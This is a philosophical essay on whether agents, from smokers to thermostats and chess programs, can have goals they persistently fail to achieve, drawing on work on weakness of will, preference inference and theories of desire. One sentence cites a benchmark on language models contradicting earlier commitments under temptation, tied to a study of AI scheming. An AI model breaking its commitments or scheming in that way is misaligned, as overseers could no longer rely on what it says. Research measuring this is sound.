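- If someone wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, she will do the first if she intentionally does either of them.
- If someone judges that one thing would be better than another, she wants to do it more.

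Together they imply that nobody intentionally buys cigarettes while judging it better not to. Yet Davidson was certain that people do this.

The optimisation-based account faces the same puzzle because it describes agents using similar principles. On this account, an agent cannot rank the predicted outcomes and then act against that ranking.

One response is to deny that weakness of will exists. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that someone who sincerely thinks she ought to do something will do it if she can. Someone who seems to be an exception either can't help herself or is only repeating what other people think she ought to do. But neither description fits an example from J. L. Austin. At a college dinner where there is one portion of an ice cream dessert for each person, he is tempted to take two. He does so calmly, without losing control of himself, and possibly against his own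 principles.

Davidson distinguished between judging what the reasons support and reaching an outright conclusion. A detective can think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty. Similarly, the smoker can judge that all her reasons together favour walking past the shop without concluding outright that walking past is better. The two principles apply only to the outright conclusion, which she never reaches, so she can buy the cigarettes without violating either. Davidson still considered her irrational, because he thought people ought to do what all their available reasons support.

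Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, objects with the example of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Sam seems to have reached the outright conclusion that abstaining is best and acted against it.

Even if Davidson is right about the smoker, his solution leaves open what her goal is. Her assessment favours quitting, but another state moves her to buy cigarettes. If her goal is whatever moves her, her goal is to smoke, and premise 2 is false of her. If her goal is what her assessment favours, a goal can fail to steer behaviour even in someone with an accurate model, and a defender of the account must explain what makes it a goal.

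### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton thinks philosophers have studied action against one's judgement when they should have studied weakness of will. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he describes a man who accepts every argument for giving up meat but has never intended to do so. He acts against his judgement, but Holton wouldn't call him weak-willed. We would call him weak-willed if he had repeatedly vowed to give up meat and then given in to a steak.

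On Holton's view, weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution. A resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to defeat temptations she expects later. Revising one can be reasonable. Someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, shows no weakness if she drinks when her thirst becomes terrible. *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2010) reports experiments in which acting against one's judgement and breaking a resolution both seem to influence how people ordinarily use the term.

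The man who eats meat also shows that someone can judge something best without having it as a goal. He doesn't plan meals without meat or avoid steakhouses. An optimisation-based account can therefore reasonably deny that he has the goal of giving up meat, so he isn't a counterexample to it.

The smoker does have the goal of quitting, but Holton's description of her preferences shows how she can fail without ever deciding to abandon it. She prefers quitting soon to not quitting, but she also prefers smoking each particular cigarette to resisting it when it is in front of her. These preferences seem compatible to her, because she can smoke this one and quit afterwards. She faces the same choice with the next cigarette, so she never quits. Fixing a date helps because after that date another cigarette breaks her resolution.

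*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models this kind of reversal with hyperbolic discounting, in which rewards lose value steeply over short delays and more gradually over long ones. One version divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the delay. Suppose Alice values a meal at a vegetarian café at 18 and a doughnut at 10. The café is seven steps away, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop five steps away. At the start, the café is worth 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25 to her and the doughnut 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67, so she sets off for the café. Four steps later, the café is worth 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 and the doughnut 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so she stops for a doughnut.

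Alice didn't foresee the reversal, so her failure comes partly from a false model of herself. Beth has the same preferences but predicts the reversal. Suppose a nine-step route to the café avoids the doughnut shop. At the start, that route is worth 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8 to her, more than the 1.67 she would get by giving in on the short route, so she takes it and eats at the café.

Beth's detour is good evidence that she wants to reach the café. Smokers often give similar evidence that they want to quit, by throwing away their cigarettes, avoiding certain friends or telling their families that they have quit. Such behaviour is optimisation for quitting, even if a later choice undoes it. Edmund Henden, a philosopher who writes on addiction, points out that many addicts try very hard to abstain, and that the same effort would be enough for most people to achieve other aims.

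A defender of the optimisation-based account might therefore say that the smoker never acts against a goal she has at the time. She wants to quit on Sunday and throws the packet away, but on Monday evening her preferences reverse and she buys another. Neil Levy, another participant in the discussion on The Brains Blog, suggests that people in her position often change their minds. A cue such as the sight of cigarettes can shift someone from judging that she shouldn't smoke to judging that today is an exception.

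This may describe many smokers, but it doesn't describe Sam, who drinks while maintaining that it would be better to stop. Nora Heinzelmann acknowledges in the same discussion that standard models of discounting can't represent such a person, because they assume that people choose what they value most at the time. According to Ginet's review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton also accepts that addictive behaviour often involves both breaking a resolution and acting against one's present judgement.

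It would also be strange if the smoker's goal vanished for a few minutes before each cigarette and returned with the regret. People normally keep a goal while doing something else, as students do when they stop studying to eat lunch. If the smoker's goal of quitting also lasts through Monday evening, she has it throughout a period in which she reliably acts against it.

### Three systems that can take control

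In *Weakness of Will*, Julia Haas (2014) explains how someone can perform one action while ranking another higher. She draws on research that distinguishes three decision systems in the brain. A hardwired system produces automatic approach and withdrawal, a habitual system stores how well actions have worked in the past, and a deliberative system predicts where different actions would lead. Each system values the options and estimates how accurate its own predictions are. The system with the highest estimated accuracy controls the choice, even if another system predicts a better result.

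Suppose the smoker's deliberative system gives walking past the shop a value of 10 and going in a value of 4, with an estimated accuracy of 0.7. Her habitual system gives going in a value of 6, with an estimated accuracy of 0.9, because she has done it hundreds of times. The habitual system takes control and she goes in. If her judgement comes from the deliberative system, she can correctly judge that walking past would be better while going in.

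On this view, relying on whichever system seems most accurate is a good policy overall, and weakness of will is a by-product of that policy rather than a malfunction. Habit also explains one of Davidson's examples, in which a man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth, judges that it would be better to stay where he is, and gets up to brush them anyway.

The hardwired system can also interfere by cutting off part of the deliberative system's search. Haas discusses an experiment in which people moved between six squares on a screen, winning or losing money with each move. They had to plan two to eight moves ahead. People tended to abandon plans that involved a large loss, even in groups where accepting the loss would have earned them more overall. About 40% also accepted a small loss on their last move, when it could no longer lead to a gain. That loss had often come before a large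 gain earlier in the game, so they seem to have learned to like it.

Haas uses the same mechanism to interpret Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level. Many of them trembled, sweated or laughed uncontrollably, which suggests that they didn't want to hurt anyone. She suggests that participants stopped considering refusal because it would have meant confronting the experimenter. When two experimenters disagreed in front of the participant about whether to go on, 19 of 20 participants stopped. But this result also fits the view that participants had a competing goal of obeying authority, since it is hard to obey two authorities who disagree.

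Some of these examples are not clearly weakness of will. Someone who no longer considers refusing, or leaving the second portion of ice cream, probably does not judge it better at that moment. Haas also describes a researcher who drove towards his old home out of habit and noticed only when he reached the street. Zina Ward, a philosopher who took part in the discussion on The Brains Blog, objects that a driver on autopilot is absent-minded, not weak-willed. She also warns that such explanations are only as good as the divisions of the mind they rely on. Moors adds that the evidence for habits is weaker than many assume, and cites five experiments that failed to induce them in people.

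The theory also has trouble explaining why the smoker fails so reliably. Haas expects habitual weakness of will to correct itself, because the habitual system gradually learns when an action is no longer rewarding. The man in bed would get up once or twice and then stop. But smoking persists for years, probably because each cigarette is rewarding in itself and maintains the habit. That explanation brings back Moors's idea that smoking serves some other end.

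Even so, Haas shows that an agent can have a model and a ranking without always using them to act. The smoker's deliberative system predicts that going into the shop will lead to smoking and ranks this below walking past. A habitual system that only stores values makes no such prediction or ranking. An optimisation-based account can say that her goal is to quit because of how the deliberative system works, but only if it doesn't require that system to control her behaviour even most of the time.

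### Whether the goal belongs to a part

A defender could go further and say that the smoker isn't a single agent. One part of her optimises for quitting, another optimises for smoking, and the second usually controls what she does. No part has a goal and acts against it, so premise 2 is false of the parts.

Scott Alexander, who imagined the blue-minimizing robot, doubts that the part behind the urge has any goal. He imagines being on a diet and feeling an urge to eat a cookie in front of him. If there were no cookie, but a red button would teleport one into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press the button. He would gladly press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies, although he would then eat fewer of them. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that removed the desire. He would also be angry if somebody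 distracted him until he missed the application deadline.

The buttons separate wanting an outcome from being disposed to do something when a cue appears, but they don't show that every urge is a disposition of this sort. One reader pointed out that his desire to read an entertaining website is unwelcome before a job interview and welcome afterwards, which makes it look like an ordinary goal that is sometimes inconvenient. Another asked why addicts find it so hard to check themselves into rehab if they would press the green button. But rehab is long and unpleasant, so an addict's reluctance doesn't show that they want to keep the urge.

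If Alexander is right, only the part that wants to quit has a goal, and that part usually loses. So the defender still has to explain how something can have a goal it rarely achieves. The defender can naturally answer that this part would bring about quitting if it had control, which makes the goal depend on what would happen in other circumstances rather than on what actually happens. But one could say the same of the whole person, so the defender still has to reject premise 1 even after dividing her into parts.

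Chandra Sripada, also writing on The Brains Blog, adds a third part, a faculty of will that determines whether a person holds back an appetite. He thinks it relies on calculations outside awareness that weigh the expected benefits of self-control against its drawbacks. The person's judgement is one input, but the result can differ from it. If so, the smoker has at least two rankings of her options, and she may not know about the one that controls her.

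Appealing to parts of a person also raises the question of whose goal it is, as it did with the liver and the bank balance. The smoker wants to quit, and it would not console her to hear that some part of her got what it wanted. Parts can explain why she throws a packet away on Sunday and buys one on Monday, but she is still the one who fails. Alexander concedes that people's conscious preferences have limited influence on their daily lives. One reader drew the opposite lesson from such arguments, that if human beings don't meet some criterion for having goals, it is easier to give up the criterion than to deny that they have goals.

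*The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) extends the idea of weakness of will to AI. It proposes an Akrasia Benchmark, which measures when a language model's response contradicts the model's earlier commitments, including when the prompt contains a temptation.

### Wires crossed

It is hard to say even what a thermostat with crossed wires would be failing to do. Suppose a device can both heat and cool, and changes the room's temperature by 2°C an hour for every degree of difference from 20°C. Wired correctly, it cools a room at 21°C and warms a room at 19°C. Crossing the wires reverses this, so the device moves the temperature away from 20°C, and does so faster as the difference grows.

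A repairer would say the device is trying to keep the room at 20°C and has a fault, but it also works perfectly as a device for driving rooms away from 20°C. Crossing the wires has the same effect as changing the sign of one constant in its rule, and nothing else in the device supports one description over the other. The designer wanted 20°C, but that makes 20°C the design objective, not the device's own goal.

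The preheating thermostat is different because it acts on a prediction. If someone crosses its wires so that the heater's switch turns on a cooler, the prediction becomes false and the room gets colder. The model-based account can treat this like the traveller's mistake and say that the device still has the goal of a room at 20°C but acts on a false model of its own output.

### Rational planners and their opposites

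The ambiguity in the crossed-wires example affects every agent if we judge by behaviour alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A rational planner produces the best policy for R, while a biased planner may produce a much worse one. An observer who wants to know what the agent values has to infer both R and p from the policy.

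Every planner has an opposite, −p, which treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A planner that maximises a reward function produces exactly the same policy as one that minimises the negative of that function. Suppose one mouse assigns 1 to the path with cheese and −1 to the path without, and picks the path with the higher number. A second mouse reverses the numbers and picks the path with the lower one. Both go to the cheese, and an observer could watch them in every possible maze without finding a difference in their behaviour.

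We can't rule out the second mouse, which hates cheese and plans as badly as possible, on the grounds that it is more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Changing two signs turns the description of one mouse into that of the other, so the two programs are nearly the same length in any reasonable programming language.

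Simplicity favours some descriptions that we don't want. One has a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces the observed policy. Another gives the agent the trivial goal of doing exactly what it did, so that the smoker wanted every cigarette and has never made a mistake. Both add almost nothing to the policy itself, so hardly any description can be shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic description of a person would be longer, because it would have to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this claim about length as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. They accept that simplicity depends on the programming language, and that someone could devise a strange language in which the realistic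 description is the shortest.

This is a serious problem for the view that a system's goal is whatever best predicts its behaviour. Even in ordinary cases, and not just unusual ones such as the traveller's, the view can't settle what an agent's goal is without assuming that the agent is at least roughly competent. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it may be false in the cases that support premise 2.

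Looking inside the agent helps, but whether a stored number is a reward or a cost depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Suppose an engineer opens up a robot mouse and finds −1 stored for the path with cheese, along with a routine that picks the lowest number. The stored numbers are more naturally read as costs, since engineers often write programs that minimise costs. Reading them as rewards would lead to the odd conclusion that the robot hates cheese and plans terribly.

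This suggests that an agent can't be the opposite of rational in every respect. If everything in it treats cheese as something to approach, it wants cheese. For an agent to fail reliably, something inside it has to conflict with what it does or with what happens. The traveller, for example, expects a station at the end of her route, and the smoker's deliberative system ranks going home above going into the shop. A person who was successfully avoiding the station, or who had no wish to quit, would show no such conflict.

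### Inferring what biased people want

People regularly work out what someone wants, even when that person behaves irrationally, and they often agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them.

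Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman show what one can infer under such assumptions. The possible agents in their program differ in their preferences, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error. Some foresee their own reversals, as Beth does, and others don't. But all of them tend towards what they value, so the program includes none that plans for the opposite.

In one test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. A program that assumed consistent preferences would infer that the agent preferred doughnuts and treat the café visit as a random error. A program that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. The deciding evidence was that the agent took a longer route to the café, which avoided the doughnut shop.

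Evans and colleagues then showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is hard to distinguish from an even split and only weakly supports the claim that people reason as the program does. Another experiment provides better evidence. When 120 people learned that an agent had previously gone to the café and knew which restaurants were open, they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of a stop for doughnuts, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour.

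The detour had another possible explanation when people didn't know what the agent believed. If a noodle shop along the way was closed, the agent might have been heading there for lunch and settled for the café after finding it shut. Both the program and the human judges gave this explanation significant weight. A false belief and a struggle with temptation can therefore produce the same walk, and telling them apart requires more evidence about the agent.

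These experiments test whether a program's conclusions match human judgements, and Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority for later work. A program that matched people's judgements perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes in them. If most people wrongly thought that every smoker secretly prefers smoking, the program would be wrong about smokers who want to quit.

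## Revised accounts that allow a goal without success

A smoker can want to quit for twenty years and never manage it. Several accounts allow for this because they no longer define a goal by what an agent achieves. Most of them are theories of desire, which is a broader notion than a goal because people desire many things they never try to get. They still bear on goals, since each has to explain what wanting something consists of when the agent doesn't succeed.

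### Acting as if one's beliefs were true

Robert Stalnaker (1984) defined belief and desire in terms of each other. Someone wants P if she is disposed to do things that would generally lead to P, supposing her beliefs were true. She believes P if she is disposed to do things that would generally get her what she wants, supposing P and the rest of her beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use these definitions in *AI Wellbeing* to ask whether AI systems have desires.

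On this account, the traveller whose mirrored map shows the station to the west rightly counts as wanting to reach it, because walking west would take her there if the map were correct. Raleigh likewise counts as wanting to find El Dorado, since his voyage would have led him there if he had been right about Guiana. If we treat a chess program's model as its beliefs, the program counts as wanting to win, because its moves would tend to beat an opponent who replied as the model predicts.

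The formula needs the clause about beliefs. If an organism wanted whatever it was disposed to bring about, then a woman who tends to stutter would want to stutter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out. The philosopher Dennis Stampe found a case that is difficult even with the clause. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, becomes nervous, and serves that way. He does what he believes will lead to a double fault without wanting one. A natural reply is that someone who wanted a double fault would also be ready to get one by other means, such as stepping over the baseline before each serve.

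Impossible goals are harder for these accounts to handle. The people who tried to square the circle believed it could be done, but there is no world in which they were right, so the formula doesn't specify what they wanted. Their defenders can say that someone who would like pi to be rational, or never to have been born, merely has a wish. But the circle-squarers spent years drawing lines and arcs, which looks like pursuing a goal.

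### A disposition that never shows

The account needs a further amendment to cover the smoker, because her beliefs about the shop are true and so can't explain her failure the way the map explains the traveller's. Defenders add that something can keep a disposition while an obstacle prevents it from showing. A glass in thick packing won't break when it falls, but it is still fragile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions, it seems that an object never has to behave in any particular way to have the dispositions it has.

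The packing is outside the glass, though, whereas the smoker's craving is part of her. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that this difference matters. They compare two men who drink milk without discomfort. Joon can't digest lactose, the sugar in milk, so he adds an enzyme to his drink. He is still lactose intolerant, and the enzyme only blocks the effect. Jim's body produces the same enzyme, but it would be absurd to say that he is lactose intolerant too and that his own enzyme blocks the effect.

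The philosopher Michael Fara thinks some internal blocks leave a disposition in place. Suppose someone is disposed to get a stomach ache from acidic food. A glass of milk may protect him for an hour without changing that disposition, but an operation on his digestive tract would remove it. Handfield and Bird are not sure he is right, but they grant the point. They conclude that a disposition is absent if the block is both internal and relatively permanent.

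By this rule, it is unclear whether the smoker is disposed to quit. Each evening's craving passes, so if the craving is the block, she keeps the disposition. But her susceptibility to cravings may last for decades, and if that is the block, she doesn't have the disposition and so doesn't want to quit. It would be odd if whether she has the goal depended on which of these we counted as the block.

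Lauren Ashwell rejects the rule. She describes a poisonous berry that anyone can safely swallow whole because its skin is indigestible. The skin is a lasting part of the berry, yet the berry still seems poisonous. Her *Superficial Dispositionalism* (2010) argues that people who accept external blocks should accept internal ones too. Johansen's *Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution* (2025) develops a theory that allows internal blocks. On this theory, an object with a disposition exerts a certain kind of influence even if something else in the object prevents the usual result.

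Ashwell had already applied the idea to desire in *Desires and Dispositions* (2009). Someone may want coffee for its taste but want to avoid it so she can sleep. Ashwell argues that such a person has two conflicting dispositions to act. The smoker could similarly be disposed both to quit and to smoke, even if she acts only on the second disposition.

A disposition can exist even if something always blocks it, as long as it would show without the block. But we have to imagine removing only the block. Milligan warns in *Whimsical Desires* that if we are too generous about the conditions that trigger a disposition, everyone with a desire will trivially have a disposition to bring about what they want, because they would do so if they were able to. A rubber ball would shatter if frozen hard enough, but it isn't fragile. A fair test of whether a smoker is disposed to quit would remove her craving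 and leave everything else about her alone. If it also changed her opinion of smoking, even contented smokers would quit.

The dispositional account does not settle whether the thermostat with crossed wires has a blocked disposition to keep the room at 20°C. One reason to say it does is that uncrossing the wires would make it keep the room at that temperature. But by the same reasoning, every working thermostat has a disposition to drive rooms away from 20°C, which only its correct wiring blocks. The preheating thermostat is an easier case, because its stored number can serve as a belief, and what it does would bring the room to 20°C if that belief were true.

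Handfield and Bird call the general difficulty the privileging problem. In their example, Saul adds 189 and 277, forgets to carry, and answers 456 instead of 466. If opposing dispositions can exist together, Saul is disposed to give the right answer and, because of his poor memory, also disposed to give the wrong one. The problem is to say what makes the first disposition the rule he is following and the second a mistake. Blaming his memory for the error requires a reason to single out the part of his brain that does the adding, as a calculator's processor does, rather than that part and his memory together. The same problem arises for the smoker, who is disposed both to quit and to buy cigarettes, though only one of these is supposed to be a lapse.

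### One outcome, several ways to reach it

Stampe's tennis player had only one route to a double fault. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) holds that a directive state, an internal state that shapes what a system does, is a representation if and only if it can contribute to an outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash she has. Because her intention prompts different behaviours in different circumstances, it helps to describe it by the outcome it is for.

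Ward contrasts such states with triggers. A motor neuron in the spinal cord can make a muscle contract only by firing, and it causes the contraction without representing a command to contract. Similarly, the heart's beating distributes oxygen without representing any instruction to the blood. A state in the premotor cortex, however, may produce a grasp with different finger and arm movements, depending on the object and the position of the hand. Even if the state has always produced the same movement, it is not a mere trigger if it would produce a different one after the loss of a finger.

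Ward also requires a specific contribution, meaning that small changes in the state lead to corresponding changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while she throws a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they help with almost everything she does.

The smoker's resolution seems to pass, because it can lead her to take many different precautions that could each help her quit. A chess program's ranking of wins above losses passes more easily, because it can lead to a win through very different moves, and reversing it would make the program try to lose.

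The thermostat's bending strip seems to be a trigger. Ward says the same of the Watt governor, a device that controls the speed of a steam engine, because its spinning arms can open or close a valve only through one chain of linked parts. However, the thermostat's dial may pass the test. If the device can both heat and cool, setting the dial to 20°C can bring the room to that temperature by either means, and turning the dial slightly changes the result slightly. If someone crosses the wires, the same setting drives the room away from 20°C, again by heating or cooling. So Ward's test, applied to what the dial causes, suggests that the wiring fault has reversed what the setting represents.

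The test also depends on how finely one divides behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if these count as different behaviours, the heart seems to have several ways of distributing oxygen. Ward considers two replies. The first is that the purpose of an explanation might determine which differences count, but then whether something is a representation would depend on who was explaining it. The second is that two behaviours might count as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. She leaves open whether anyone can develop the second reply without arguing in a circle.

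Failure is also a problem for the reasons behind the test. Ward ascribes directive content because it explains how a system reliably reaches an outcome when conditions vary, but the smoker doesn't reliably reach any outcome. Her resolution instead explains her varied attempts. And no state in Raleigh could have contributed to finding El Dorado, because El Dorado did not exist.

One can solve Raleigh's problem by treating goals as built from parts. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), goals are compositional, meaning they combine systematically with other representations. Someone who can aim to run the Boston marathon and can aim to avoid injury can also aim to run it without injury. Raleigh could look for cities and for gold, so he could look for a golden city even though none existed. The circle-squarers could similarly combine the idea of a square with the idea of having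 the same area as the circle.

Passing Ward's test is not enough for having a goal. She counts blueprints and flashing yellow traffic lights as directive representations, but a blueprint doesn't have the goal of building a house. The representation has to belong to something that acts on it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe AI agents in a simulated town whose program stores their goals as sentences in a file. One agent's file included planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. The sentence could lead to the party in many ways, but only because a language model read it and planned accordingly.

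### Functions that survive malfunction

A damaged heart that no longer pumps properly still has the function of pumping blood. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan define desire in a similar way, as a state whose function is to produce actions that satisfy it. Functions of this kind depend on history. A thing's function is, roughly, what earlier things of its kind did that explains why more of them exist. A thing can therefore have a function even if most things of its kind never perform it, as with sperm cells, which all have the function of fertilising an egg although very few do.

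The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this handles the tennis player well. His belief that he will double-fault may cause him to do so, but that isn't the belief's function. Appealing to function might also solve the privileging problem, and Handfield and Bird mention evolutionary function as a possible answer. If Saul's brain has the function of producing correct sums, 456 is a mistake however often he gives it.

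On this view, the smoker's desire to quit has the function of getting her to quit, although it has never succeeded. Evolution didn't select for giving up cigarettes, so this function has to come from a general capacity to form new desires and act on them. Her desire for a cigarette comes from the same capacity and has a function too. The account can explain how both desires exist, but not why we call one her goal and the other a temptation.

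If designers as well as evolution can give things functions, the account gives a clear answer about the thermostat. The device with crossed wires is for keeping the room at 20°C and is malfunctioning. But this only repeats the repairer's description, and it treats the design objective as the device's own goal. The problem is worse with a chess program, because its makers may have built it to win games in order to sell computers. The account then has to explain why winning is the program's goal and selling computers is not.

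The philosopher Carolyn Price, whose work Ward discusses, offers a way to limit this. On one reading, Price ascribes a goal only where the same movement can serve different functions on different occasions. Someone may raise an arm to greet a friend or to shade her eyes, so we have to mention her goal to explain why she raised it. The heart moves blood for the same purpose every time, so its function is enough to explain why it does this.

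But Price's limit excludes too much. It implies that a system that guides an animal back to its birthplace to mate represents no goal, because the movements it produces always serve that one purpose. Ward objects that such a system could contain a state that makes the animal swim in water and fly in air, and that this state would represent the destination. The limit may also include too much. A bacterium's whip-like tail moves it sometimes towards food and sometimes away from danger, but this alone doesn't show that anything in the bacterium represents food or danger.

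Relying on history raises another problem. If an exact copy of a mouse came together by accident, it would run to the cheese and get round obstacles just as the original does. But its brain states would have no history, so on this account they would have no functions and the copy would not want the cheese.

### What the reward system learns from

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder explains desire in terms of the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine. He holds that an organism wants P if it uses representations of P to drive reward-based learning. For example, when a mouse notices that it has found cheese, its reward system strengthens the behaviour that led it there. On this theory, the actions and feelings that a desire commonly causes are not part of the desire itself.

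Schroeder's account explains how a desire can stay constant while its effects vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cares about a child's welfare and is readier to help when wide awake than when sleepy. It seems wrong to say that he cares less about the child when he is sleepy. A theory that equates desire with readiness to act has trouble with such cases, whereas Schroeder can say that the desire is the same but less able to influence his behaviour.

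On this theory, whether the smoker wants to quit depends on whether the thought of having quit acts as a reward. Suppose she crosses off each day without a cigarette, and seeing the crosses makes her more likely to repeat whatever helped her not to smoke. Then she wants to quit, even if such days are rare. Nicotine also causes the brain to release dopamine. If it does so chemically, without her representing smoking as something good, she may acquire a habit of smoking without a desire to smoke. That would be a principled reason for treating quitting as her goal and smoking as a lapse, though it doesn't apply to people who also enjoy the company of other smokers.

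On this account, the thermostat wants nothing, however someone wires it, because it doesn't learn. The account is less plausible for chess programs. A program that learned from won and lost games might have wanted to win during training, but it would stop wanting to once its developers ended the training, even though it went on choosing the same moves. A program whose developers wrote its method for ranking positions by hand would never have wanted to win.

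The theory also implies that a creature could want sunny days without being pleased by them or doing anything to bring them about, and even without being able to move or feel. Schroeder accepts this because he thinks science can discover what desire is, as it discovered what water is. He may be right about desire in animals with brains like ours. The theory is much less convincing as an account of goals, because a creature that has no tendency to bring about sunny days isn't aiming at them.

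### Pictures of how things should be

On Richard Ngo's proposal, the smoker has a goal-model, an inner picture of a life without cigarettes. A goal-model doesn't have to score every possible outcome. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, because they evaluate almost any possible world by a few simple features, and goal-models as local but deep. For example, an architect may have a detailed sense of how the parts of a cathedral should fit together without being able to say how much worse another cathedral would be, or what gamble between the two she would accept.

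Someone with such a picture can compare it with how things are and move towards it. Ngo thinks this works best close to the goal, as when a chief executive keeps a company on course. A student who hopes to run a company one day is too far away to do this and first has to choose between plans. He suggests that people make such choices to maintain a conception of themselves, for example as good or successful, and that they sometimes ignore evidence against it. This could explain part of the smoker's failure. If she thinks of herself as someone who is about to quit, ignoring how many packets she has bought protects that conception just as well as quitting would, and takes less effort.

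A reader of the essay described an AI system, the decision transformer, that literally steers by a picture of success. It learns to predict what happens in recorded games. To make it play, one specifies that the player eventually wins and has it predict the player's next move. It often plays well, but it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to lead to a win.

Suppose half of all smokers eventually quit. On a typical evening before they do, these people buy cigarettes 80% of the time, while the other smokers buy them 95% of the time. Among smokers who walk past the shop on a given evening, 80% eventually quit, compared with about 46% of those who go in. A system that assumes it will quit, and then does what such a person would probably do tonight, will still buy cigarettes on four evenings out of five. The assumption of success influences its behaviour, but usually leads to the worse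 choice.

Ngo's proposal doesn't explain what makes a picture a goal. He describes a goal-model as the same type of thing as a world model, but an accurate picture of a smoke-free life could equally be a prediction, a fear or a daydream. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, since a belief should match the world while a desire calls for the world to match it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have not agreed on what this means. If it means that desires tend to make the world match them, success is part of the definition again. The thermostat's setting has the same problem, because it could equally represent the temperature to avoid once the wires are crossed.

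Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, which are sequences of actions and observations, rather than a ranking of outcomes. They propose that an agent's picture of the world depends on its goal, because the agent groups together whatever is equally good for that goal. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat six routes as one. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to separate the routes that pass her café from those that don't.

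Amir and colleagues also assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which predicts what it will observe after each action. The goal determines how the agent groups those predictions. So a new desire for coffee can change which routes the walker distinguishes without changing where she expects them to lead. Their view is therefore less of a threat than it seems to the optimisation-based account, which says that an agent's predictions and its ranking can change separately.

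They also measure how far an agent is from its goal. Suppose the smoker walks past the shop on one evening in ten and would like to do so on nine in ten. The distance is

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 1.76

The larger this distance, the less likely her present habits are to produce the desired pattern by luck. With those habits, the chance that she walks past on at least nine of ten evenings is about nine in a billion. If she already walked past half the time, the distance would be about 0.37, and if she never did, it would be infinite. Even then she would keep her goal, because the goal is the ranking, whatever her position in it.

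When a goal is too far away, Amir and colleagues let the agent revise it. Their procedure inserts an intermediate state that the agent can reach with a limited change in behaviour and ranks it between the present state and the desired one. The smoker might first aim to resist on three evenings in ten. Similarly, a chess player does better to develop her pieces first than to plan a checkmate too many moves away to foresee.

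However, because the ranking covers experiences, it can't distinguish reaching a goal from perfectly seeming to reach it. An explorer who wanted only certain experiences would be as satisfied with a flawless imitation of El Dorado as with the city itself. Raleigh presumably would not have been, since he wanted gold that he could bring home. Ascribing a ranking to the smoker also requires evidence that the ranking is hers, which the distance doesn't provide.

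### How much failure a goal can survive

All these accounts allow an agent to have a goal that it never achieves. They differ in what else the agent can lack.

| Account | What has to remain when the agent fails | When the goal is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker's dispositions | A readiness to act that an obstacle may hide | Removing the obstacle would change nothing |
| Ward's directive states | A state that could serve the outcome in several ways | The state can only trigger one behaviour |
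| Millikan's functions | A history that gives the state its job | The state never had that job |
| Schroeder's reward theory | Learning that treats the outcome as a reward | The outcome no longer drives learning |
| Ngo's goal-models | A picture of how things should be | The agent no longer has the picture |
| Amir and colleagues' rankings | An ordering of possible experiences | The ordering changes |

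Three smokers who all say they want to quit, and who smoke equally often, show where the accounts disagree. The first throws away packets and takes the long way home to avoid the shop. Her goal of quitting explains much of what she does, even though she always gives in later. An observer who knew only that she smoked every day could not explain why she kept buying cigarettes and throwing them away.

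The second smoker makes no such efforts, because her craving is too strong for her even to begin an attempt. But she regrets each cigarette, notices any news about treatments, and would quit the same day if a drug removed the craving. Her goal explains these things too. Some philosophers hold that a desire is whatever plays enough of a set of typical roles, such as prompting action, giving pleasure at the thought of success and directing attention. On this view, a desire can completely fail to play one role as long as it plays enough of the others.

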